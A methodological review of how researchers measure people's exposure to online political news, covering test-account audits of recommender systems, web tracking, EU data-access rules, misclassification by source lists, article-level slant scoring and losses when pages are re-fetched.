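Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Google gives supporters of the Civic Union different results for "civic union". She can't tell from P417's saved result page alone, because she has nothing to compare it with. She can create a comparison using test accounts, which are automated or scripted user profiles. She sets up two identical profiles, has one visit the party's website every day for a week, and then has both search for "civic union" at 19:02. If the results differ, the visits are the likely cause.

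Search engines also vary their results at random, so a test can identify only the likely cause of a difference in results. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes how a study of eight search engines dealt with this. A browser extension ran the searches on cloud computers and deleted cookies and other stored history after each query. Every seven minutes, all the profiles started their next search at the same moment. The researchers also ran several computers under identical conditions to measure how much the results varied for no known reason.

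They saved the result pages with WebTrack, the tool that Makhortykh and Urman's group had built for volunteers. A test-account study can therefore collect the same kind of page content as a tracking study, using scripts instead of people.

Some audits deliberately use profiles with no history. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes more than 12,000 automated sessions in the French "National News" section of YouTube during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each session ran in a fresh, isolated browser that the researchers deleted afterwards. This design measures what YouTube recommends when it has no data about the visitor, so it captures curation but not personalisation.

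To study personalisation with test accounts, researchers have to give each account a history and check that the platform has registered it. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers assigned each account a political side and used it to look up channels from that side, including an election candidate, two cable news outlets and an influencer. They then requested recommendations for each account, ten at a time, and coded about 60 videos per account as left-leaning, right-leaning, neutral or non-political.

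The coders watched those videos in a separate browser. This was valid because TikTok had chosen the list for the account, but the videos were the same for everybody. So for a feed of public videos, researchers may need only a list of what the platform selected, as long as they record the list at the time and look up the videos before anyone deletes them.

### Whether reading news elsewhere changes YouTube

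Most YouTube audits vary only what an account watches on YouTube. Google also collects data about people's visits to other websites, for example through Google Analytics, a service that about 45% of websites use to measure their traffic. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, designed an audit to find out whether reading news on other sites changes YouTube's political recommendations and its recommendations of misinformation. It works like this:

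1. Each test profile starts with an empty browser and watches one sports video, because YouTube's homepage shows no recommendations until a visitor has watched something. The researchers save the first recommendations as a baseline.
2. The profile opens 20 news articles, accepts tracking where the site asks, scrolls, and stays for up to a minute on each.
3. The profile returns to YouTube's homepage, and the researchers collect the new recommendations.
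4. The profile repeats the reading and the return to YouTube once a day for five days.

Four groups of profiles get articles from outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check classifies as extreme-left, left, right or extreme-right. A fifth group gets articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has tagged as misinformation, and a control group gets no articles. The researchers run the experiment both in Chrome, which allows tracking across sites by default, and in Brave, which blocks it. None of the profiles is signed in to Google.

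The first results cover 100 profiles, with 23,854 videos recommended before the reading and 27,162 after it. In Chrome, the titles and transcripts of the recommended videos became slightly more similar to false claims that PolitiFact had checked. Their cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are and has a maximum of 1, rose by 0.0134. There was no such increase in Brave. Chouaki and colleagues have not yet labelled the videos' political leaning, so the audit does not show whether reading partisan news shifts YouTube's political recommendations.

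Even the misinformation result is weak. The increase is tiny, and Chouaki and colleagues give no margin of error for it. A video that debunks a false claim could also score about as high as one that repeats it, since both use many of the same words. The comparison with Brave does help rule out a change in the news during those five days, because such a change would have affected both browsers.

If larger tests confirm the effect, it will be harder to imitate a real person with a test account. A test account with exactly P417's YouTube viewing history might still get different recommendations unless it also had her reading history from other sites.

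### What test accounts cannot show

Researchers often give test accounts very simple histories, such as a long run of videos that all promote misinformation, but few people use YouTube like that. Auditing such an account shows how the platform responds to that pattern of use, but not how many people have similar histories or what those people see.

A finding of little personalisation is open to the same doubt. Ulloa and colleagues cite an audit of Google News by Haim and colleagues, who created four profiles with different lifestyles and media habits. Only 2.5% of the 1,200 results were exclusive to particular profiles. This could mean that Google News hardly personalised its results, or that a few invented habits gave it too little information to personalise them.

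Platforms can also detect the scripts. Yandex, a Russian search engine, allowed so few requests from each IP address that Ulloa and colleagues collected only the first page of its text and news results. When a script exceeded the limit, Yandex blocked it with a CAPTCHA.

### Running scripted searches in volunteers' browsers

Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, avoided invented histories by running their scripts in real people's accounts. In 2022, they had 99 people in the United States install TubeCapture, a Chrome extension that operated YouTube in the background for nine days. It ran 88 searches about the 2020 presidential election and opened 45 videos, of which 15 supported false claims about the election, 15 opposed them and 15 were neutral. After each video, it clicked on the one YouTube would have played next, and repeated this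 until it had a trail of five recommendations.

TubeCapture collected everything in two windows at once. The participant was signed in to YouTube in one of them, while the other was an incognito window, where YouTube could not use the participant's account. Since both windows were open on the same computer at the same time, neither the participant's location nor breaking news could explain a difference between them. Juneja and colleagues measured personalisation as:

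personalisation = 1 − (videos in both lists / videos in either list)

If each window showed ten videos and eight appeared in both, there would be 12 different videos in total, and the score would be 1 − 8/12, or 0.33. They also used measures that accounted for the videos' order.

The search results were nearly the same in both windows, but the trails of recommendations were very different. Some of that difference may come from random variation in YouTube's recommendations rather than personalisation, because each participant had only one incognito window. A different video early in a trail can also change every video after it.

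The signed-in and incognito trails contained different videos, but the signed-in ones did not contain significantly more or less election misinformation (p = 0.53). The starting video mattered more, as trails that began with a video supporting the false claims contained more misinformation than the others, for Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. These results weaken the argument that researchers must save what each user saw, because a researcher who wanted only the average amount of misinformation would have got about the same answer from incognito windows.

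The researchers chose the searches and starting videos, so they could compare how YouTube treated different people, but they could not tell how often participants would have come across such videos on their own. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that people might word their searches differently and might never have watched the starting videos. Web tracking records what people actually search for, but few of them type the same query at the same time, which makes it harder to compare their results.

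TubeCapture also captured pages in situ without web tracking. It saved pages in participants' own browsers, but only those it had opened itself. Before each new set of starting videos, and again at the end, it deleted the YouTube history it had created, so that participants' later recommendations would not be full of videos about election fraud.

### What companies record and what they share

A social media company's servers select the posts each user sees, so the company can log what it showed all of them, on both phones and computers. Volunteers cannot provide nearly as much coverage, so academics used Meta's records in the Facebook 2020 election study.

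Platform data is difficult to rely on because the company decides what to share and for how long. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

TikTok and Meta offer newer research interfaces that let approved researchers look up public posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, checked how complete these were. They used one test account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok before the German election of February 2025, and saved every post the two feeds recommended, over 4,000 in all. When they looked for the same posts through the research interfaces, they could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

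Much of the gap on Instagram has since closed. For most of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. By November 2025, it had lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the posts in the sample.

Deletion is a more lasting problem. On 4 March 2025, a week after the collection ended, 53.57% of the political posts from TikTok were still online, compared with 79.15% of the other posts. A researcher relying on the interface would therefore have underestimated how political the feed had been.

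Even a complete interface of this kind would not show P417's feed. A researcher could learn that a post existed and roughly how many people had viewed it, but not whether P417 was one of them.

### What researchers can get under EU law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, obliges the largest platforms and search engines to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", including risks to elections. The duty applies to services that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. The covered companies include Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

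Article 40(12) covers data that are already public. Researchers must apply directly to the company for these data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Article 40(4) covers data that are not public, for which researchers must apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision, and most of the large platforms are based in Ireland.

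The non-public data could include what an address log lacks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what researchers can request, including "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories" and the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations. If Facebook keeps such a history for P417, that history could show all 40 posts from her evening, and perhaps also why the software chose them. Companies can ask the regulator to amend a request, but commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusal.

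In a September 2026 talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS said that regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Applicants must work at academic institutions, have no commercial interests, meet strict security standards and show that they cannot get the data any other way. They must also apply separately for each platform.

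DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The team learned in February that it had failed on five of seven points, including proof of its independence from commercial interests. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

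By the autumn of 2026, Article 40 had given researchers only public data, and companies had not always provided even that. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Bekavac and Mayer report that the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over the same obligation.

### Asking users for their own files

Users can get their own data much more easily than researchers can. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and the large platforms offer this as a download. In data donation, participants request the file, take out anything they want to keep private, and give the rest to the researchers. The file can go back years and usually includes what they did on their phones. Participants don't need to install a tracker, and knowing that researchers would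 see the data can't have affected what they did before the study.

But these files mostly list what the user did, which is engagement. If P417 was signed in to Google, her file could include her search for "civic union" and the article she opened, but not the other nine results. Her Facebook file would normally include her likes and comments, but not the posts she scrolled past.

TikTok is a partial exception because its file lists the videos the user watched. The app plays one video at a time, so this list is close to a record of exposure. But researchers still have to look up the videos, and by then some will have disappeared.

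### Whether the record has to come from the browser

Christner and colleagues make a good case that researchers must record personalised content during the visit, but the record doesn't have to come from the user's browser. A log that Facebook made as it sent P417 the posts would work just as well, and so would a recording of her screen.

Facebook's log could be better than a saved page, because it could cover a user's phone and include the data that the software used to choose each post. A researcher who only wants to know whether a certain kind of browsing history changes the results can use test accounts, without recording any real person's screen.

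One reply is that a company's log comes from the company that the researchers are investigating. Because Bekavac and Mayer had saved the Instagram feed independently, they could discover that half of the posts were unavailable. If they had relied on Meta's interface, they would have had no list of the missing posts. Researchers would likewise need some pages captured on users' devices to check whether an exposure history obtained under Article 40(4) was complete.

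The other reply is that a browser extension can cover sites run by different companies. P417 used Google, the Daily Post and Facebook within a few minutes. To reconstruct her evening from company records, a researcher would need separate approvals for Google and Facebook, and a way to match P417's records across the two. Article 40 would help with the Daily Post only if the newspaper's site were large enough for the Commission to designate it as a very large platform. A browser extension could record all three visits under one participant ID. Juneja and colleagues also recommend that future audits follow the same people across several search engines and social media platforms.

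Browser capture also depends partly on the companies, as WebTrack's trouble with Chrome's rules showed. A company can stop an extension from working, but it can't choose which of the saved pages the researchers see.

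## How often source labels misclassify political exposure

Researchers have to decide which visits in a browsing record were political. Most check each visit against a list of sources, so they wrongly count football reports on listed sites as political and miss political posts in a gardening group. Adam and colleagues could count both kinds of error in the data they collected with WebTrack in spring 2020.

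### Political pages in 10,000 visits

The 1,185 participants in Germany and Switzerland made 2,084,400 visits between 17 March and 26 May. Sites on the researchers' news list accounted for 8.39% of these visits. Adam and colleagues searched the saved pages for political terms and found that political pages on those sites made up only 2.53% of all visits. Political pages across all sites, including the news sites, made up 11.98%.

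For a typical 10,000 visits, those percentages work out as follows:

| | Political page | Non-political page | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site on the news list | 253 | 586 | 839 |
| Any other site | 945 | 8,216 | 9,161 |
| Total | 1,198 | 8,802 | 10,000 |

If the dictionary of political terms labelled every page correctly, a researcher who treated all news visits as political would be right about 253 of 839, a precision of 30%. She would find 253 of the 1,198 political visits, a recall of 21%. The F1 score, which combines the two, would be 0.25.

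A common improvement is to keep the list of news sites but exclude their non-political pages, such as sport. Classifiers that use only the web address can do much of this. Excluding these pages removes the 586 visits wrongly counted as political, but recall stays at 21% because the other 945 political visits went to sites not on the list.

Those 945 are errors in a study meant to measure how much politics people come across. But a researcher measuring how much political journalism people read would deliberately leave out a party's website and a neighbour's post about the council.

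### How many of the 945 could be mistakes

The dictionary was not always right, and the threshold for counting a page as political was low. Only 0.25% of the different terms on a page had to be in the dictionary, so one politician's name was enough on a page with 400 different terms. A recipe page could count as political if the extracted text included a sidebar of headlines.

Counting visits is also a crude way to measure political exposure. P417 spent a quarter of an hour on Facebook, where six of the 40 posts were political. This would count as one political visit, the same as a long article about the rent cap.

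In earlier work on journalistic texts, the dictionary had an F1 score of 0.76. On hand-coded documents from a wider range of sources, Adam and colleagues report scores of 0.84 and 0.82. These are macro averages, so each is the mean of the F1 score for political pages and the F1 score for non-political pages.

Two features of the testing suggest that the scores are somewhat too high. First, the researchers chose the 0.25% threshold because it gave the highest score on one of the hand-coded sets, a random sample of 262 pages from the tracking data. Second, a single person coded those pages, and three experts then reviewed only the cases where that person and the dictionary disagreed. This review could turn an apparent dictionary error into a correct answer, but it couldn't find pages that both had got wrong.

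A macro-averaged F1 score does not show the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-political pages that the dictionary wrongly flagged. Suppose, as an invented example, that 31 of the 262 pages were political, and that the dictionary found 23 of them but also flagged 12 of the other 231. The F1 score would be 0.70 for political pages and 0.96 for the rest, which average 0.83. A false-positive rate of about 5% is therefore consistent with the results Adam and colleagues report.

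A small error rate matters here because there are so many visits to sites off the news list. With a false-positive rate of 5%, up to about 460 of those 9,161 visits could be wrongly counted as political, nearly half of the 945 that were counted. That would leave about 485 political visits on other sites, still more than the 253 on news sites. The same rate would remove up to 42 of those 253. With both corrections, the news list would have a precision of 25% and a recall of 30%.

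The dictionary also missed some political pages. If it missed the same share on and off news sites, both true counts would be higher, but the recall would not change.

The false-positive rate would have to be nearly 8% for the 945 political visits on other sites to fall to the number on news sites, and a little over 10% to explain all of them. So the exact figure of 11.98% deserves little trust, but the finding that news sites supplied less than half of the political pages is fairly robust.

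### The pandemic, the missing sites and the news list

Tracking began just as Germany and Switzerland were closing schools and shops. The rules for hand-coding counted pages about health care, education and working conditions as political if they treated these as matters for a whole group or for society. A university's website would seldom meet that condition in an ordinary spring, but a notice about closed lecture halls in April 2020 might have. The pandemic probably raised the number of political pages outside the news. It also gave people more reason to read political news, so it is hard to say whether it raised or lowered the list's recall.

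The 2.08 million visits also leave out a good deal of browsing. WebTrack's deny list covered sites such as banks and online shops, and Adam and colleagues also excluded online surveys and pages that were not mainly in German. Most of this browsing presumably had nothing to do with politics, so leaving it out raises all three percentages. If there had been as many excluded visits as included ones, and none had contained politics or news, the political share of all browsing would have been 6% instead of 12%. Precision and recall would have stayed the same, because they don't depend on the non-political visits to other sites.

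Precision depends heavily on which sites are on the list. Adam and colleagues' list contains hundreds of newspapers and broadcasters, but also the shopping channel QVC, Astro TV, Comedy Central and Cartoon Network. Visits to those four sites count as news visits but are almost never political. A researcher with a shorter list of newspapers and public broadcasters would probably get precision above 30% and recall below 21%.

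### A larger count from page titles

Researchers studied the same question with different data from 7,266 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland. Participants submitted their browsing histories three times using Web Historian, a browser extension that reads the history already stored on a computer and lets the user send it to researchers. The histories contained over 106 million visits. The researchers had the address and title of each page, but not its text. They trained a small multilingual language model to classify pages as political or not from their titles.

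News sites accounted for 3.4% of visits, and 25.8% of those news visits were political. On all other sites, 1.6% of visits were political. In 10,000 visits, that makes 340 news visits, of which 88 were political, and about 155 political visits elsewhere. The news list therefore had a precision of 26% and a recall of 36%. (The researchers' own figure, which they averaged slightly differently, is that 6.6 of every 10 political visits were outside the news.)

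In both studies, most visits to news sites were not political, and most political visits were to other sites. Political pages made up 12% of visits in the WebTrack data but only about 2.4% in the three countries. The pandemic and the excluded sites explain some of this difference. The method may also contribute, because a gardening page that mentions a minister once could be classified as political from its text but not from its title.

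The larger study is more vulnerable to false positives because it found so few political pages outside the news. If the model wrongly flagged just 0.7% of the non-political visits to other sites, about 67 of the 155 visits it flagged there would be false, and the remaining 88 would only equal the number on news sites. The model's accuracy, precision and recall on the test titles imply a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. The rate for ordinary browsing must be lower, because at 5% the model would have flagged nearly 500 visits instead of 155. Most titles in a browsing history, such as those of an inbox or a shopping basket, are presumably easier to classify than the test titles. But the researchers' own checks suggested that the model was more likely to call non-political pages political than the reverse.

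Some of the political pages also appeared in the data because of how participants were recruited. People who join a survey panel often belong to several, and some of the surveys they fill in are about politics. After the researchers removed visits to survey sites, the political share of non-news browsing fell from 2.0% to 1.4% in the United States, changed much less in Poland, and didn't change in the Netherlands. There were still more political visits outside news sites than on them.

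### What counts as a political page

The three-country study did not count visits to newspaper homepages as political in its main results, although homepages usually carry political headlines. When the researchers counted them as political, the political share of news visits, and therefore the precision of a news list, rose from about a quarter to roughly half.

The studies also define politics differently. The three-country study includes articles about sexual assault and gun crime. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* excludes crime reports unless they concern policy, and criticises earlier American studies as too lenient. It found that news ranged from 0.8% of visits in the United States to 2.7% in Spain. Its stricter definition would lower the precision of a news list, because fewer of the articles would count as political. The effect on recall is less clear, because a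 strict definition also excludes pages on other sites.

### Whether the errors are the same for everyone

If a news list missed the same proportion of everyone's political visits, a researcher could still use it to compare people. She would underestimate each person's political browsing but rank the people correctly.

However, the three-country study found a difference between groups. People with little interest in politics saw more political content outside news sites than on them, whether the researchers measured interest by survey answers or by how much news people read. Relying on a list of news sites would therefore understate how much politics these people see and exaggerate the gap between them and keen news readers.

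The visits outside the news also seem to be worth counting. The researchers compared people's browsing with their answers in three surveys, and found that political pages on other sites predicted political attitudes about as well as news visits did. In the Netherlands, for example, people who saw many such pages believed fewer false statements than people who saw few. The difference was 3.85 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.79 points between people who visited news sites a lot and those who visited them little. ("Many" and "few" here mean one standard deviation above and below the average.)

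These are associations, and people who already know a lot about politics may be more inclined to click on political content on any site. But the results give no reason to treat political content on an entertainment site as trivial while counting every visit to a newspaper's site as political exposure.

### How an article's slant differs from its outlet's

A researcher can know that a page is political and still get its slant wrong by assuming that it matches the outlet's. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured how often articles depart from their outlet's average. They collected about a million articles on politics and public affairs, nearly everything of that kind that some 100 leading American outlets published online in 2019. They scored them like this:

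1. Two raters with graduate degrees read 3,759 of the articles and scored each from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). They saw the headline and text but not the outlet or the address. They considered partisan wording, how close the article came to either party's position, and whether it dwelt on issues that matter most to one party's supporters.
2. When the raters disagreed about the direction of an article's slant, which happened 6% of the time, a research assistant scored it too. His score replaced that of the rater he disagreed with.
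3. The researchers used 3,033 of the scored articles to train a language model, Google's Gemma 3, for the task, and kept 726 for testing it.
4. The model scored all the articles, after the researchers had masked the outlet's name wherever it appeared in the text.

On the test articles, training raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the raters' from 0.50 to 0.71. The model's scores also had a correlation of 0.83 with those of Ad Fontes Media, where one person each from the left, centre and right rates every article. This second comparison is useful because both of the original raters described themselves as weakly liberal.

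Only 30% of the variation in slant was between outlets, and the other 70% was between articles in the same outlet. Random scoring errors would inflate the 70%, so Braghieri and colleagues calculated it from the human raters' scores instead of the model's, and used the disagreement between raters to estimate and subtract the error. This works if the raters erred independently. If both tended to misread the same articles in the same way, some of the 70% is still error.

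The average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article were 0.88 points apart on the scale, yet at least half of each outlet's articles were either neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet as a whole. Opinion pieces account for much of the spread. Across all outlets, 43% of opinion pieces scored at least 2 in either direction, compared with 2% of other articles. A label for the whole site assigns the same slant to a columnist's attack on the president and a report of the president's schedule.

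### How much the outlet average hides

An outlet's average slant misrepresents the difference between what Republicans and Democrats read only if the two groups choose, or receive, different articles from that outlet. If supporters of both parties visited the *New York Times* and picked articles at random, each article could be far from the newspaper's average, but the errors would cancel out and the average would describe both groups' reading correctly. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that outlet labels miss 70% of the difference between the two groups' reading.

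Braghieri and colleagues measured this with a polarisation index:

polarisation index = (average slant of Republicans' articles − average slant of Democrats' articles) / 5

They divide by 5 because the scale runs from −2.5 to 2.5 after they merged the few most extreme scores with their neighbours. An index of 1 would mean that everyone read only the most extreme articles on their own side, and an index of 0 would mean that both parties' supporters read articles with the same average slant.

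For articles that Facebook users clicked on in 2019, the index was 0.16 when the researchers scored each article and 0.10 when they gave it its outlet's average slant. The gap between the parties on the slant scale was 0.78 points using article scores and about 0.51 using outlet averages, so the outlet labels captured roughly two-thirds of the gap. Whether researchers score sites or articles also affects the dispute over what Facebook's feed shows people.

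Facebook's data did not include party registration, so Braghieri and colleagues estimated it from the political pages that users liked and from a comparable set of Twitter users. They checked the result against the browsing records of 1,613 registered Democrats and Republicans. After they matched the two datasets for period and articles, the index from the browsing records was only 3% higher.

The researchers also sorted reading sessions by how people had arrived at the outlet. An outlet label was good enough for people who started from a news site's homepage. Among them, the gap in average slant between Republicans and Democrats was 0.50 points overall but only 0.01 points within the same outlet. The two groups went to different newspapers but read articles with about the same average slant once there. Among people who arrived from social media, the overall gap was 0.52 points, and 0.12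 points remained within outlets. The 0.12 figure is uncertain because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

A list of outlets may be all a researcher needs to study whether the Civic Union's voters and their opponents go to differently slanted newspapers. It is a worse guide to what people read after clicking a link in their feed. It would also be a poor guide to any single visit, however the reader arrived, because there are no other visits to cancel out the error.

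Braghieri and colleagues collected the articles from the outlets' websites and matched them to clicks by address, so their analysis did not require a copy of what each reader had seen. Their results support classifying articles by content, but they are not evidence for or against saving pages during the visit.

### Scoring a story by its audience

Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Curation Bubbles*, reached a similar conclusion about outlets by scoring each story by who shared it, without measuring the slant of any text. For the main analysis, they matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to American voter records, which included an estimate of how likely each person was to be a Democrat. They converted this estimate to a scale from −1 (most likely) to 1 (least likely). A story's score is the average score of the people who shared it in 2017 and 2018, counting repeated shares, and an outlet's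 score is the average across all shares of its stories.

The *Wall Street Journal* had a score of −0.34, close to the average for political stories on Twitter, where the users leaned left. But that score often described its individual stories poorly. The ten with the most Republican audiences were largely conservative opinion pieces, while the ten with the most Democratic audiences were all news reports with content that was good for Democrats or bad for Republicans.

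Green and colleagues argue that labels are least reliable for outlets in the middle. An outlet can score near 1 only if nearly all its stories circulate among Republicans, but it can score near 0 in two ways. For example, the Daily Post might publish two articles about the rent cap. If supporters and opponents of the Civic Union share both articles equally, the newspaper's score near 0 describes each article well. If supporters share only one and opponents only the other, the newspaper gets the same score, but the score is wrong for both articles.

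To find out how often this happens, Green and colleagues calculated the range in which a story's score should fall if its audience were a random draw from the outlet's. The range is:

outlet's score ± 2.57 × (standard deviation of the outlet's shares / √number of times people shared the story)

The *New York Times* had a score of −0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.59. An editorial denouncing the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, had 175 shares, so its score should have been between −0.70 and −0.47, but it was 0.25. The researchers then widened every range by 0.1 in each direction to avoid counting trivial differences.

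Only 5% of *New York Times* stories fell outside the wider range. The proportion was generally higher for outlets with scores closer to 0, on both Facebook and Twitter. It depends partly on how often people share the stories, because a story with few shares has a wide range, which makes an unusual audience hard to distinguish from chance.

### Why the two measures disagree about the *New York Times*

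At least half of the articles in the *New York Times* were neutral or leaned right when classified by their text, but 95% were close to the newspaper's left-leaning average when classified by their audiences. Both results can be true, because if Republicans avoid the newspaper for its reputation, even a conservative column in it will have mostly Democratic readers. Green and colleagues acknowledge that reputations can be self-fulfilling in this way.

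The measures also differ on news agency reports. When a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet publish the same report, Braghieri and colleagues' method gives both copies the same slant because the words are the same, while an audience score would usually differ between them. The text-based measure is better for studying whether people meet opposing arguments, and the audience score is better for studying whether supporters of different parties share the same stories.

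Audience scores do reflect content to some extent. Green and colleagues had people judge whether 1,000 of the stories would appeal more to Democrats, to Republicans or to both equally. These judgements correlated at 0.75 with the stories' own audience scores and at 0.55 with the outlets' scores. The difference would probably be smaller in a random sample of stories, because the researchers deliberately oversampled stories whose audiences differed from their outlet's.

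### Whether article-level records predict what people know

If counting visits to sites is a poor measure of exposure to politics, it should also be a poor guide to what people learn. *Beyond Surveys*, by Cardenal et al., tested this with the Russian invasion of Ukraine, using three months of web-tracking data from five democracies. They counted all visits to news sites, used machine learning to identify visits to political articles and to articles about Ukraine, and checked which of these counts predicted how much people knew about the invasion.

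Only visits to articles about Ukraine, and the time people spent on them, were significant predictors. Visits to news sites were not significant once the researchers controlled for how much news people said they followed and for other characteristics.

The likely reason is that domain-level records don't show what people read on a site. Two people may each visit the Daily Post 50 times in a month, one for the war and the other for the football. Their domain-level records are identical, so a researcher can't use them to explain why one knows more about the war. When many people in a sample differ in this way, the link between reading and knowledge looks weaker than it is.

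The invasion was a good test case because few people expected it, so they can't have formed their news habits in order to follow it. But people who already cared about Ukraine may have read more of the articles and known more of the answers, so the study doesn't prove that the articles taught them anything. Visits to news sites also explain less after controlling for how much news people said they followed, because the two partly measure the same habit.

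The comparison also favoured the article-level measure because the articles and the questions were about the same event. The domain-level count would have had a better chance with questions about many political subjects, since people who often visit news sites will probably have read about some of them.

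## What is lost when researchers fetch the page themselves

The argument for saving pages in the user's browser does not rule out researchers downloading articles like P417's themselves, since the Daily Post presumably sends everyone the same text. Ulloa and colleagues tested this approach by collecting two copies of the pages from the same visits.

### One visit, two copies

The participants lived in Germany and had installed GESIS's browser plugin for one or both of two tracking waves between July and December 2023. Whenever the plugin sent a saved page, a server at GESIS requested the same address from the website. If P417 had taken part, her browser would have sent the rent cap article at 19:06:05, when she moved on to Facebook, and the server would have fetched its own copy moments later.

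The comparison covers 34,108 visits that 412 people made to news articles. For visits in the last 30 days of the second wave, the server fetched each address again 30, 60 and 90 days after the visit.

The researchers fetched each address with one of two popular programs, Trafilatura or Requests, chosen at random. Neither could run JavaScript. Trafilatura always sent websites the same identifying signature, while the researchers set Requests to send one picked at random from a pool of common browser signatures.

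GESIS maintains the plugin, so it benefits if fetched copies perform badly. But several of the researchers' choices favoured the fetched copies. Besides spreading out their requests, they dropped 1,403 visits whose two copies were more than 12 hours apart. They also counted repeated loads of a page within 20 seconds as a single visit, because that cutoff gave the smallest differences.

### Measuring the difference between two texts

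The researchers compared the copies using the normalised Levenshtein distance:

distance = smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other / number of characters in the longer text

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Suppose that P417's browser saved the headline "rent cap passes" and the server fetched "rent cap passed". One replacement turns the first into the second, and each has 15 characters, so the distance is 1/15, or about 0.07. If the server had received nothing, all 15 characters would need deleting, and the distance would be 1.

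The distance is also close to 1 when the user sees a whole article but the server gets only a subscription notice. Turning a 4,000-character article into a 200-character notice takes at least 3,800 edits, so the distance is at least 0.95.

The average distance of 34% in the GESIS results came mostly from articles that were missing altogether, not from every article changing by about a third. Once the researchers had removed menus and adverts, most distances were near 0 or near 1, because the server had usually received either the article or something else entirely. Journalists' later corrections made little difference.

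### Place mattered more than delay

With no delay, the average distance was 33.8% in the first wave and 45.4% in the second. The delay test gave these results:

| Delay after the visit | Average distance | Requests that returned an error, out of 12,668 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.6% | 404 |
| 30 days | 52.1% | 704 |
| 60 days | 52.9% | 728 |
| 90 days | 53.1% | 751 |

(The first row differs slightly from the figure for the second wave because the test used only the last 30 days of it.)

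Fetching the page from another computer lost 46.6 points even when the server did it immediately, and waiting three months added 6.5 points to the loss. Nearly all of this extra loss came in the first month, and the change between 30 and 90 days was not statistically significant. A researcher who starts fetching a week after the visits instead of a month after can reduce the loss by a few points at most.

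Some of those 6.5 points may not be due to time. The server kept requesting pages from the same websites, some of which may have started blocking it while the articles were still online.

A researcher checking the error counts would have had very little warning. In the first wave, only 35 of 12,326 requests (0.3%) returned an error, although the average distance was 33.8%. Websites mostly sent the server a page that loaded normally but wasn't the one the participant had seen.

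These figures are for the articles' main text. Averaged over both waves, the distance was 40.1% for the main text, 49.9% for all the text on the page, and 71.8% for the HTML code. Researchers usually ignore the text around an article because they want to know what the article was about. But if P417's page listed five other political stories beside the rent cap article, those headlines were on her screen too, and the server might have received five different ones.

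### Why the server received a different page

The server was in a different location from the participants' browsers. It also had no subscriptions, was not logged in to any site, had not accepted any cookie notices, and used a program to request pages.

Ulloa and colleagues looked at 100 articles for which a classifier had given the two copies very different topics. 84% of them required the visitor to do something before reading, and paywalls and logins made up 73%. This is good evidence that paywalls matter, but the 73% figure may not hold for the whole loss, because the researchers picked the articles from the two topics with the most suspicious results.

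Blocking was another cause. Between the two waves, *Der Spiegel*'s website began to block Trafilatura but not Requests, probably because Trafilatura always used the same signature. In the second wave, the two programs' average distances for that site were 74 points apart, even though they ran on the same server and the addresses were randomly assigned between them. On the other sites, the two programs did about equally well.

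The news portal msn.com is harder to explain. It supplied 31.3% of the visits, and its distances were large enough to raise the average for all portals. Its articles may have needed JavaScript. The researchers doubt that JavaScript mattered much in general. They checked 30 articles with distances between 0.2 and 0.8 and found only three for which running it might have helped. But if a page needs JavaScript to display any text, its distance will be close to 1, so this check would have missed it. They also searched the article texts for words such as "javascript" and found them for only 487 addresses, but a blank page wouldn't contain those words.

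The researchers call the 33.8% loss a lower bound for simple programs that make few requests, which seems right. It is not a lower bound for all outside scraping, because a team with a full browser and subscriptions to the main newspapers would probably lose less, although it would have to write separate instructions for many of the sites.

### Which articles go missing

The losses were uneven, so they would bias estimates of what people read in a way that random losses would not. The differences between the copies were among the smallest for commercial broadcasters, which earn their money from advertising, and hyperpartisan sites, which want as many readers as possible. Newspapers and magazines more often had paywalls. A researcher who analysed only the articles she could fetch would therefore tend to underestimate how much of people's reading came from the established press and overestimate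 the share from hyperpartisan sites.

Paywalls probably also make the losses uneven between readers. If P417 subscribes to the Daily Post, she reads the whole article while the researcher's server gets an invitation to subscribe. The people who pay for news would then be the ones whose reading is hardest to recover. (This is an inference, as the experiment did not compare subscribers with other readers.)

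Fetching the pages also distorted the topics. Ulloa and colleagues ran the same classifier on both copies of each article, so its mistakes should have affected both sets about equally. The saved pages yielded 78.2% more articles on domestic commerce than the fetched ones. The fetched pages yielded nearly five times as many articles with no recognisable topic. They also yielded 31% more articles on technology, counting only labels that the classifier was fairly confident about.

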